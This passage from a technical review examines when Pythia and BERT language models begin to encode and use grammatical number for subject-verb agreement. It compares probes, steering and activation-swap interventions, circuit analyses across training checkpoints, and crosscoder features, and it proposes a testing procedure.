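Both onsets come from the steepest-rise rule described earlier, which measures slope per unit of log training step. The behavioural onset of 1,414 is the geometric mean of 1,000 and 2,000, so it means only that accuracy rose fastest somewhere between those steps. The decodability onset is a weighted average over layers. Layers whose curves rise fastest between steps 128 and 256 have an onset of 181, and those whose curves rise fastest between steps 256 and 512 have an onset of 362. The average would be 297 if the later group had about 71% of the weight.

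Learning can start before the steepest rise in accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 50% at step 512, 62% at step 1,000 and 76% at step 2,000. On a log scale of steps, the second interval is slightly steeper, so the onset is its geometric midpoint, step 1,414, even though accuracy had already risen 12 points by step 1,000.

The two curves also come from different tests. The probe used Wikipedia sentences with attractors, while behaviour was measured as average accuracy on six sets of agreement pairs from BLiMP. Part of the lag could therefore arise because one test's sentences are harder than the other's.

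The baseline for the probe matters even more. The last word before the verb could explain most of the probe's accuracy, and the probe didn't clearly beat that baseline until after about 1,000 steps. If we count information beyond the last word as decodable from that point, the lag could shrink to a few hundred steps or vanish, since behavioural performance rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

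Wang and colleagues give a third date, step 357, for the first peak of Concept Energy. This measure starts from the gradient *g* of the word-prediction loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest. It then computes how much of the squared gradient lies in the directions *U* that the probe uses:

Σ |*U*ᵀ*g*|² / Σ |*g*|²

To compute the final score, the team compares this share with a random subspace's share on a logarithmic scale, then subtracts the result for a control probe. Since 357 and 297 are less than half a checkpoint interval apart, the team treats the two events as simultaneous.

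Wang and colleagues warn against reading step 357 as the point when the model begins to use grammatical number. Squaring the gradient discards its sign, so the measure can't distinguish a push towards "plural" that favours "are" from one that favours "is". The measure also averages over many positions in ordinary text, where the next word is usually not a verb that shows agreement. A high value means the loss is sensitive to the probe's directions, perhaps because those directions also help predict other words.

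### Steering along the probe's direction

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compares probes with an intervention in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. The probes were almost perfect in every model from step 1,000 onward, with an AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of at least 0.990.

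The models' own answer scores took much longer to separate the same examples. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, it levelled off near 0.71.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the output, Xun steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the push. The result is the average change in the answer's score, compared with the effect of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that a push towards the answer made it less likely, and all four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive,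 but it appeared only in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. With 48 tests, one would expect about two such exceptions by chance.

Xun concludes that internal representations become readable long before they affect the output. If this held for syntax, a probe trajectory would be very weak evidence of when the model begins to use it. But Xun tested only non-syntactic tasks, in four groups: a contrast between answer formats, resistance to distracting cues, the ability to override a learned bias, and interference from related material. The probes may also have read surface features of the prompts, since they were already near ceiling at the first checkpoint and the checkpoints include no untrained model for comparison.

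Xun's result also conflicts with evidence on syntax. Steering had no significant effect in any fully trained model in Xun's study, but in the CausalGym benchmark, Arora and colleagues found that swapping activations along probe directions strongly affected how fully trained Pythia models chose between grammatical continuations. The studies used different tasks, and several other differences in design could also explain the conflict.

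One difference is the size of the edit. A swap copies its value from another sentence, so the size of the change matches the model's own encoding, whereas Xun's main comparison uses a push of length 1 at every checkpoint. In the largest model, the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. The push was therefore about 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end, when moving a state from −2.16 to 2.16 would take a push of 4.32. The oversized early push might also explain some of the negative effects, since it could produce states that later layers don't normally receive.

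Xun argues that the push was not too weak, because the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. This is evidence against the push's size being the whole explanation. But the average effect of a unit push never exceeded 0.016, and random pushes in the three largest models typically had effects between 0.012 and 0.033, so a small real effect in those models would have been hard to detect.

Xun also reports that the effect was at most 0.11% of the component's size in the three largest finished models, and takes this to mean that the model increasingly ignores the encoded property. But the percentage divides a change in the answer's score by a length in the hidden state, which has different units. It falls whenever the component grows, even if a unit push changes the output as much as before.

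The outcome measures differ too. Xun compared the answer's score with the highest score among all other tokens, so the measure may miss the effect if the push lowers the intended rival's score but a third token scores highest. Arora and colleagues compared the odds of two particular continuations. They also used the most effective word position in each layer, whereas Xun edited one site chosen in advance.

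### Where steering works

The choice of layer may be especially important. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's readout directly to the hidden states of earlier layers and measured how often the correct answer scored highest. This accuracy, called linear accessibility, predicted where steering would work. Across about two dozen concept pairs, such as "Europe" and "Asia", concepts with higher peak accessibility were easier to steer, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five fully trained models.

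Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, trained probes scored above 93% at every layer, but steering in early layers had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer with the best probe raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

If the sites Xun chose had low linear accessibility, probes there could be near-perfect and steering could still fail, even in a model that uses the property. Billa found steerable concepts in fully trained Pythia models of five sizes, rising from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion. The correlation between accessibility and steering effect is partly due to the many concepts with almost no accessibility and no steering effect. Among the nine concepts in Pythia-2.8B with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation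 was only 0.50.

However, a model may still use a layer's information when its accessibility is low. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number information at the subject harmed BERT's agreement most in the earliest layers, long before the prediction at the verb. Attention can move that information to another word, and later layers can transform it, before it affects the output. Linear accessibility predicts whether a simple push towards a word will work, which is a narrower question than whether the model uses a property.

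### Steering that improves during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha also pushed hidden states along directions from probes, but with much larger steps. Their results changed during training. Their prompts assign a one-word task to each of several entities, add distracting words, and then ask for the task of one entity. The model has to recall which word belongs to which entity, so this again doesn't test syntax.

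In one version of the experiment on Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% during training, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. The two curves had no detectable difference in onset, with an estimated lag of a factor of 1.15 in training steps (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.63). The probe already beat its baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset may have been earlier. A large gap can develop by the end of training without a clear delay at the start, because one curve rises faster and further.

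The team intervened by pushing the hidden state away from the model's wrong answer and towards either the correct answer or the answer that the probe had decoded. The push was half as long as the hidden state. The table shows the share of wrong answers that this corrected. The control was a push of the same length in a random direction.

| Model and step | Pushed towards correct answer | Pushed towards probe's answer | Random direction |
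|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Late in training, steering works well in the same model family where Xun found almost no effect. The studies use different tasks and measures, but the larger intervention plausibly explains part of the difference.

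The table can't show when use begins either. At step 1,000, even a push towards the correct answer hardly helps Pythia-1.4B, perhaps because the model doesn't yet respond to the encoded answer or because the early probe found a poor direction. The layers also differ between checkpoints. As Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, a successful push doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

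They also tested the common inference that the readout has discarded information when a probe recovers the right answer on trials that the model gets wrong. They fitted one decoder to the last hidden state and another to the model's scores for the 25 possible answers. On the fully trained Pythia-1.4B's errors, neither decoder was detectably better. The score decoder's log loss minus the hidden-state decoder's was −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The decoders had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test could have missed a modest difference. But the result is compatible with the scores containing everything that the decoder found in the hidden state.

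The same comparison would help explain the gap in agreement at step 512. If a classifier could tell singular from plural subjects using only the scores of "is" and "are", number would already be affecting the output.

### Correct verbs without syntax

A model can also choose correct verbs before it uses the relevant syntax. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked agreement in the PolyPythia models, which are Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters trained with different random seeds. They scored each combination of singular and plural nouns separately and found three phases.

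At first, the models prefer whichever verb form is more frequent. They choose "is" over "are" after almost every prefix. For most other verbs, the plural form is more common, so they choose "know" over "knows". Between about steps 128 and 512, they begin to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rises sharply for "The athletes near the bikes" and falls for "The athlete near the bikes". After that, accuracy improves on all combinations.

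The choice between "is" and "are" shows why an average can hide these phases:

| Prefix | Always "is" | Agree with the last noun | Agree with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% |

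When a model moves from the first rule to the second, it changes how it chooses every plural verb in the table, but its average score stays at 50%. In sentences without an attractor, such as those with only "The athletes" before the verb, this change raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. A researcher who tested only those sentences would conclude that the model had learned agreement, although it had learned only to copy the number of the previous word.

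At that stage, number is both expressed and used, but the model isn't using syntax, because it doesn't identify the subject.

These phases may also help explain the early gap in He and colleagues' results. In their simple test, the last noun is always singular, so a model following either early rule would always choose "is" and score exactly 50%, as observed at step 512. In the test with varied prepositional phrases, the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 prompts, so a model that followed the last noun would score 52%. The observed scores were 48% and 49%. At step 512, the hidden state may already contain the subject's number while the output still depends on verb frequency or the nearest noun.

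The later scores of 90% and above on prepositional phrases exclude both of these rules, but not agreement with the first noun, which is the subject in all of these prompts.

Michaelov and Arnett's results also affect the estimate of the lag in Pythia-410M. In their tests, average accuracy began to rise between steps 256 and 512, close to the decodability onset at step 297 that Wang and colleagues report for the same model size. The behavioural onset at step 1,414 comes from other sentences and marks the steepest rise. Pythia's tokeniser splits some singular verb forms, such as "admires", into two tokens, and the same phases generally come later for these verbs. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory and suggest that the first two phases may reflect a general shift from predicting by word frequency to predicting from the previous word.

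## Does the model's use of syntax change after probe accuracy levels off?

In Pythia-1B, the agreement probes that He and colleagues fitted to the last hidden state were already almost perfect at step 512. Their accuracy had almost no room to rise after that, so the curve would look flat even if the model later computed agreement in a completely different way. Interventions at later checkpoints can detect such a change, and they do in Pythia-1B. The model's agreement is accurate by about step 2,000, but the attention head that matters most for it then hardly matters at step 143,000.

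### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues traced the circuit for subject-verb agreement, the set of components that produces the behaviour, in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The components were attention heads and the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block. The team wrote prompts like "The guard near the doctors", using 16 nouns for people as subjects and six prepositions. They used 400 minimal pairs to find the components and 192 others to test them.

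In each pair, the base and the source differ only in the number of the subject. The agreement gap *G* is, as before, the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities, here the base's verb minus the source's, averaged over pairs. A component, or a group of components, gets two scores. The second is the swap score already introduced, in which the component takes its activity from the source prompt:

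necessity = (*G*(base) − *G*(averaged)) / *G*(base)

sufficiency = (*G*(base) − *G*(swapped)) / (*G*(base) − *G*(source))

For *G*(averaged), the model processes the base prompt while the component's activity stays at its average over many prompts.

Suppose the gap is 3.48 for the base and −3.48 for the source. If averaging a group of components lowers the gap to 0.76, the group's necessity is 78%. If swapping them lowers it to −2.29, their sufficiency is 83%. The two scores would be equal if all contributions added up and the average lay midway between singular and plural. They can differ because later components respond non-additively to the change.

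### Stable agreement from step 2,000

Up to step 512, all the models had a fixed preference for singular verbs, which kept their accuracy below 2%. By step 2,000, the ten Pythia-410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%). Their median accuracy fell to 91.7% by the end of training, while their median gap barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39. Over the same period, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The errors Pythia-1B still made at the end of training were on prompts with an attractor.

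The gap is steady after step 2,000, so a component's scores can't change much just because the model has become more confident. A large change means the computation has moved to other components. Before agreement emerges, the gap is close to zero, so the ratios are unreliable.

### Fewer neurons at the subject

Yao and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributes to the correct verb by multiplying its activity at the subject by the gradient of the agreement gap. They ranked the neurons by this estimate and looked for the smallest top-ranked group whose necessity and sufficiency both reached 50%. The table gives the size of that group, and the median covers all ten runs of Pythia-410M.

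| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

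Most of the decline comes between steps 2,000 and 18,000, after the models have learned agreement. The later, smaller groups are mostly subsets of the earlier ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final group. The circuit therefore seems to narrow to neurons it already contained.

A poor ranking at early checkpoints could produce the same decline, since it would take more neurons to reach 50%. The team checked this in Pythia-1B with a second version of the score, which also counts a neuron's effects through later feed-forward blocks. Under either version, the 16 top-ranked neurons provided 11 to 12% of the possible gain in necessity at step 2,000 and 52 to 55% at the end. This agreement makes a ranking error less likely, though both versions rely on gradients and could share a weakness.

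Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions to the decline. Their neuron counts rebounded when the training loss suddenly spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 later concentrated its circuit again, and it kept its agreement accuracy even though none of its 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end. Seed 4 lost much of its agreement ability, relearned it, and finished training with a large group that included only one of its earlier 35 neurons.

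The neuron groups in seeds 2 and 9 also grew late in training, without such spikes, but kept nearly all their earlier neurons. Some of this growth may be measurement error, because the team tested only group sizes that are powers of two and interpolated between them. The counts also depend on the threshold. At 70% instead of 50%, Pythia-1B's count rises again at the last checkpoint, probably because the final model also relies on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb. The table counts neurons only at the subject, so a small count doesn't mean the whole circuit is small.

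### From layer 15 to layer 13

In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer, layer 15, are at first mainly responsible for carrying the subject's grammatical number to the last word, and a head in layer 13 later takes over. Each score below is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency scores.

| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | under 2% |
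| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Yao and colleagues also tested which head each important neuron works through. They swapped a neuron's activity, then repeated the swap while blocking the change from passing through a given head, and attributed the drop in effect to that head. Early in training, the important neurons mostly worked through head 7 in layer 15. As the layer 13 head grew stronger, many neurons worked through both heads, and by the end of training most worked through the one in layer 13.

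The new route is also less direct. The layer 15 heads take the number almost entirely from the subject, while the layer 13 head also takes it from the preposition. At the end of training, swapping only what the layer 13 head reads from the subject had a sufficiency of 38%. Swapping only what it reads from the preposition had a sufficiency of 18%, up from 4% at step 18,000. Arora and colleagues found a similar change in Pythia-1B, which came to pass information through intermediate words for "any" and for filler-gap dependencies.

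The ten Pythia-410M runs don't follow one pattern. The set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in every run, but the most important head stayed the same in four. In the other six, the new most important head was in an earlier layer three times, a later layer twice, and the same layer once. The handover in Pythia-1B is therefore only one possible outcome, and a different run of the same model might keep its original head.

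### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to 18 neurons and the layer 13 head. Ten neurons at the subject are strongly active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular nouns and non-nouns. The head carries this information to the last word, where three of the other eight neurons promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. Fixing those five at their average activity raises the agreement gap by about 25%.

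The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Combining the same head with nearly all the feed-forward neurons along the route, about 6,000 times as many as the circuit has, raises these scores to 83% and 88%. The head alone scores 67% and 68%.

Within the head's 256-dimensional output, the team used DAS to find a single direction that carries the number. This direction scores 71% on both necessity and sufficiency, while the other 255 dimensions score slightly below zero on both. The direction has about the same effect as the whole head, and changing everything else in the head has almost no effect. This suggests that the model normally uses this direction, and that DAS isn't just exploiting a dormant pathway, as it can do.

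The circuit also works on sentences that played no part in finding it:

| Test | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| "The guard" | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| "At the office, the guard near the doctors" | 85% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

Many agreement tests don't show whether the model just agrees with the first noun. Sentences beginning with a phrase such as "At the office" help test this. Their first noun is always singular, so a model following that rule would choose singular verbs throughout and have an average gap near zero. The actual gap was 4.33, so the fully trained Pythia-1B doesn't follow the first noun here, and the circuit carries the number of the subject.

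The failure with "often" suggests that the eight neurons at the last position work mainly when that position holds a noun. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism. It omits a weaker route through layer 15 and the first feed-forward block, which may be where the model constructs the number.

### The same algorithm with different parts

A model can change which components it uses for a task without changing its algorithm. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity on every connection outside it with activity from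 a prompt that had a different answer.

Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the algorithm only on the name task described earlier, in which the correct next word is the name that the prompt doesn't repeat. The final model solves it in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on that information, and a third group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected kind. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it didn't shift dramatically after the circuit had formed.

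Individual heads did change roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. This supports the idea that the algorithm stays the same even when the heads that carry it out change, although a share of just over 50% means other processes may also contribute.

For agreement, Tigges and colleagues recorded only which components belonged to the circuit and how many there were. The Pythia-1B results are consistent with a stable algorithm at a coarse level, since at both early and late checkpoints neurons encode the number at the subject and a late head moves it to the verb's position. At a finer level, the procedure changes, because the preposition plays a growing role. Whether the algorithm counts as stable therefore depends on how much detail its description includes.

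Tigges and colleagues found no general trend in the size of circuits over training, whereas the other study found that the number of agreement neurons usually falls. These results may be compatible, because Tigges and colleagues counted each feed-forward block as one component, however many of its neurons the circuit used.

Evidence suggests that such changes also occur in tasks other than agreement. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the number of components needed to recover 80% of a model's performance on one task fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000. One head helped early in training, but at step 32,000 removing it improved the result.

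*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a late change in another model, OLMo-2-1B. The circuit for the name task had a necessity of 50 to 70% through most of pretraining, but only 9 to 13% after a short final phase on a different data mixture. Accuracy on the task also changed during training, so this is a less clear case of a mechanism changing while behaviour stays stable.

### Following features across checkpoints

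Circuits show where a model processes number, but not what its components respond to. *Crosscoding Through Time* addresses this with a crosscoder, a small network that describes the hidden states of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Fitting a separate list to each checkpoint would leave no direct way to match the features. For a given token, let *h*ₖ be the hidden state at checkpoint *k*. The crosscoder computes

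*f* = max(0, Σ *E*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*)

and reconstructs each checkpoint's state as

*D*ₖ*f* + *b*ₖ

Each checkpoint has its own matrices *E*ₖ and *D*ₖ, but all checkpoints share the feature values *f*. Training penalises reconstruction errors and rewards leaving most features at zero, so that each active feature is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. If a feature matters at only one checkpoint, its column in the other checkpoints' *D*ₖ can shrink towards zero.

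The team applied this to the middle layer of Pythia-1B, with 16,384 features. To score a feature's causal contribution to agreement, they estimated how much setting it to zero would shift the log probabilities from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They then expressed the size of each effect as a share:

share at checkpoint *k* = |effect at *k*| / Σ |effects at all checkpoints|

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three checkpoints would have shares equal to those effects, and a feature with effects ten times as large would have the same shares. The team estimated the effects from gradients and checked the most important features by removing them one at a time. In comparisons between two checkpoints, the shares and the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945.

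The table gives examples from a comparison of steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The team described each feature by looking at the text that activated it most.

| Feature responds to | Share at step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
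| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tend to respond to particular words or endings, and later ones to whole grammatical classes. *Crosscoding Through Time* concludes that the model builds more abstract features even after its accuracy has levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a much longer training run.

Much of the move towards abstraction nevertheless comes before accuracy levels off. The general feature for plural nouns gained its influence between steps 512 and 2,000, while accuracy on the agreement tests was still rising. The changes between step 2,000 and the end of training are more mixed. A direct comparison of those two checkpoints found a feature for regular and irregular plurals that mattered mainly at step 2,000, while the features that mattered mainly at the end included detectors for prepositions, line breaks and first names.

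The late preposition feature fits with the layer 13 head, which increasingly reads number from the preposition in the same model, but nobody has tested whether the two are connected. The crosscoder also covers only one layer, and its reconstructions are least accurate at the final checkpoint. Replacing the model's states with them raised the loss by 0.03 at step 512, 0.16 at step 2,000 and 0.54 at the end, so the feature list may miss more of what the model uses at the end than at earlier checkpoints.

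### When the probe's directions move

Probes themselves can detect some late changes if one measures more than their accuracy, as the rotating probe subspaces in the PolyPythias models showed. In the BERT models of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, the probes' subspaces rotated by about 45° between consecutive checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 10,000, and still by 5 to 20° at the end of training. Subspaces from runs with different seeds were over 80° apart, close to the 90° of unrelated subspaces, although the probes scored about equally well.

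For parts of speech, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels (Voita and Titov's measure) also kept falling after the score had levelled off, so this information was still becoming easier to extract. Average scores can hide progress on individual dependency relations, such as links between clauses, whose scores levelled off only around step 100,000.

A subspace can rotate during training without the mechanism changing. If the later layers adjust to match, the model performs the same computation in different coordinates. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call their study correlational and recommend interventions for questions about particular tasks.

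Like erasure, those interventions need a new direction at each checkpoint. Suppose the model encodes and reads grammatical number along one direction, and a researcher swaps activations along an older direction at an angle *φ* to it. The swap transfers only a fraction cos *φ* of the difference, and a fraction cos *φ* of that change reaches the output, so the measured effect is cos² *φ* of the true one, or 88% at 20°, 50% at 45° and 3% at 80°. With a fixed direction, the model could appear to be gradually ceasing to use number when only the direction that encodes it had changed.

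### Which claims about reliance are affected?

The model's mechanism can change while probe accuracy stays flat. In Pythia-1B, the set of components involved changes over training. But at every tested checkpoint from step 1,000 onwards, altering components that carry the subject's number strongly affects the choice of verb, so the general claim that the model uses number to choose the verb still holds.

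Claims about a specific head, neuron, layer or direction are less secure, because they apply only to the checkpoint where someone tested them. One would be right to conclude at step 2,000 that agreement depends on head 7 in layer 15, and at step 143,000 that this head hardly matters. A probe on the last hidden state couldn't distinguish the two situations, because grammatical number reaches that state by either route. Probes on each layer at the verb's position might do better, because the route used at step 143,000 delivers it two layers earlier.

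Estimates of when the model starts using syntax are especially prone to error. Suppose a researcher finds the layer 13 head in the finished Pythia-1B and then looks for it at earlier checkpoints. It becomes the most important head only at some point between steps 8,000 and 18,000, although the model already got 99% of the pairs right at step 2,000. The researcher would be dating the final mechanism, which arrived thousands of steps after the model began using number by another route.

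It is also unclear whether the later mechanism is more syntactic than the earlier one. Yao and colleagues suggest that the diffuse early circuit is a scaffold for a more specialised one, and compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later finds a general solution. But they tested only the final circuit on new sentence types, and accuracy was slightly lower at the end of training than at step 2,000. Testing the early circuit on the same sentences, especially those where the subject is not the first noun, would show whether the model started with a narrower rule.

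## How should one test whether a checkpoint uses syntax?

Together, the studies described so far suggest a way to test one property, the grammatical number of the subject. The researcher chooses sentences in which only the subject predicts the verb form, fits a probe at every checkpoint, changes the encoded number, and measures how far the probabilities of the two verb forms shift. Repeating the measurement with control edits and on models trained from other random seeds shows how much of that shift to trust.

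### Sentences in which only the subject predicts the verb

A test set in which every sentence has an attractor creates a shortcut. In the Wikipedia sentences that Wang and colleagues used, the last word alone predicted the verb's number 84.7% of the time. Making each noun singular or plural independently of the others removes this shortcut. For example, the template "In the office, the guard near the doctor" has three nouns, which gives eight versions.

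If all eight singular and plural combinations of the three nouns are equally common, a model that always agrees with the first noun, or always with the last, is right half the time. A model that agrees with the majority of the three nouns is right 75% of the time. Accuracy well above 75% therefore rules out all three shortcuts. The probe's training and test sentences should have no nouns in common, and both forms of each verb should be single tokens.

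### Fitting the probe and swapping the number

At each checkpoint, the researcher fits a linear probe for grammatical number to every layer, at the subject and at the last word. Number counts as decodable only where the probe beats its baselines, such as the untrained model and the words alone. The choice of layer must not depend on the test sentences. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older Pythia analysis because its best layer was chosen by test accuracy.

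The intervention then replaces the state's value along the probe's direction with the value from a source sentence that differs only in the subject, such as "In the office, the guards near the doctor". As in CausalGym, the effect is how far this moves the log odds of the two verbs towards the source's verb. Averaging over singular and plural base sentences cancels any general push towards "is", because that push counts as positive when the base subject is plural and negative when it is singular.

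Repeating the swap for "office" and "doctor" shows whether the effect is specific to the subject. A model that makes the verb agree with the last noun also uses grammatical number, but swapping the number of "doctor" would have a larger effect in that model than swapping the number of the subject.

The average should cover all the test sentences, including those the model already gets right. In the recall task of Ravulapalli and Chadha, pushing Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's answer at step 8,000 corrected 56 of 298 wrong answers. But overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, so the push must also have made about 60 of the 102 correct answers wrong.

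### Did the edit change number and nothing else?

Canby and colleagues check the edited state with validation probes, which are separate from the probes that produce the edit and are trained on different sentences. In their test on BERT, the edit targets the subject's grammatical number and should preserve the number of the noun just before the masked verb. They selected the validation probes' training data so that the two numbers were independent, because otherwise a probe for one noun's number could partly rely on the other's.

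Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target. Let *q* be the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" after the edit. For a property with two values, the formulas reduce to

completeness of a flip to plural = *q*

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2 |*q* − 0.5|

A perfect erasure leaves the probe undecided, at 0.5. Selectivity here means how little the other property changed, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word. If the validation probe for the other noun gives "plural" a probability of *r* before the edit and *r*′ after it, then

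selectivity = 1 − |*r*′ − *r*| / max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.63 gives a selectivity of 0.70. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness near zero, so its reliability is also near zero.

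The comparison covers six methods. INLP and RLACE erase grammatical number from the hidden state, and RLACE looks for the smallest subspace whose removal prevents a linear probe from detecting number. AlterRep flips the state's components along the directions that INLP finds. Three gradient methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) adjust the state, within a fixed limit, until a small neural probe classifies it as having the opposite number. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer at its most reliable setting.

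| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from AlterRep flipping number while INLP erases it. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, so comparing layers with a single method may partly measure where that method works.

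More reliable edits also tended to lower BERT's agreement accuracy more, with AlterRep reducing it from 98.6% to nearly zero. Canby and colleagues take this as support for their measure. However, a perfect flip should make BERT get almost every verb wrong, while a perfect erasure should still leave it right about half the time. Comparing drops in accuracy therefore favours flips even when both kinds of edit work perfectly.

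High reliability doesn't by itself make an edit a good test of use. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, dispense with the probe and push the state along the gradient of the score difference between the two verbs. They report higher reliability than earlier methods on agreement sentences and CausalGym tasks, in Pythia-70M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the last layer, their direction is simply *w*(are) − *w*(is), and a push of length ε raises the score difference by

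ε |*w*(are) − *w*(is)|

This gain depends only on the readout. The push would change the verb even at a checkpoint whose hidden states contained no information about the subject, so it can steer a model but can't show when the model began to use grammatical number.

### Random directions of equal size

The control edit should move the state as far as the real edit does, but a swap along a random direction usually doesn't. If *d* is the difference between the source and base states, a swap along *a* moves the state by |*a* · *d*|. For a random direction in *n* dimensions, this is typically |*d*| / √*n*. Pythia-1B's states have 2,048 dimensions, so a random swap typically moves the state about 1/45 of the distance between the source and base states.

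Arora and colleagues used a swap of this kind as their random baseline. In Pythia-1B, probe directions had over a hundred times the effect of this baseline, but part of that gap may exist only because the random swap changed so little. A fairer control adds a random vector of the same length as the change made by the real swap. Xun matched the length of random pushes in this way.

If the researcher uses distributed alignment search (DAS), the arbitrary-label control ("dog" and "give") also needs a new direction at every checkpoint, because DAS has an effect even in an untrained model.

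Testing many layers and checkpoints also produces false positives. With 20 checkpoints and 16 layers, a 5% threshold would give 16 false positives on average if there were no real effects. One safeguard is to require the effect to persist across checkpoints. He et al. did this when decoding word categories, which they counted as decodable only once accuracy had stayed above a threshold for three successive checkpoints.

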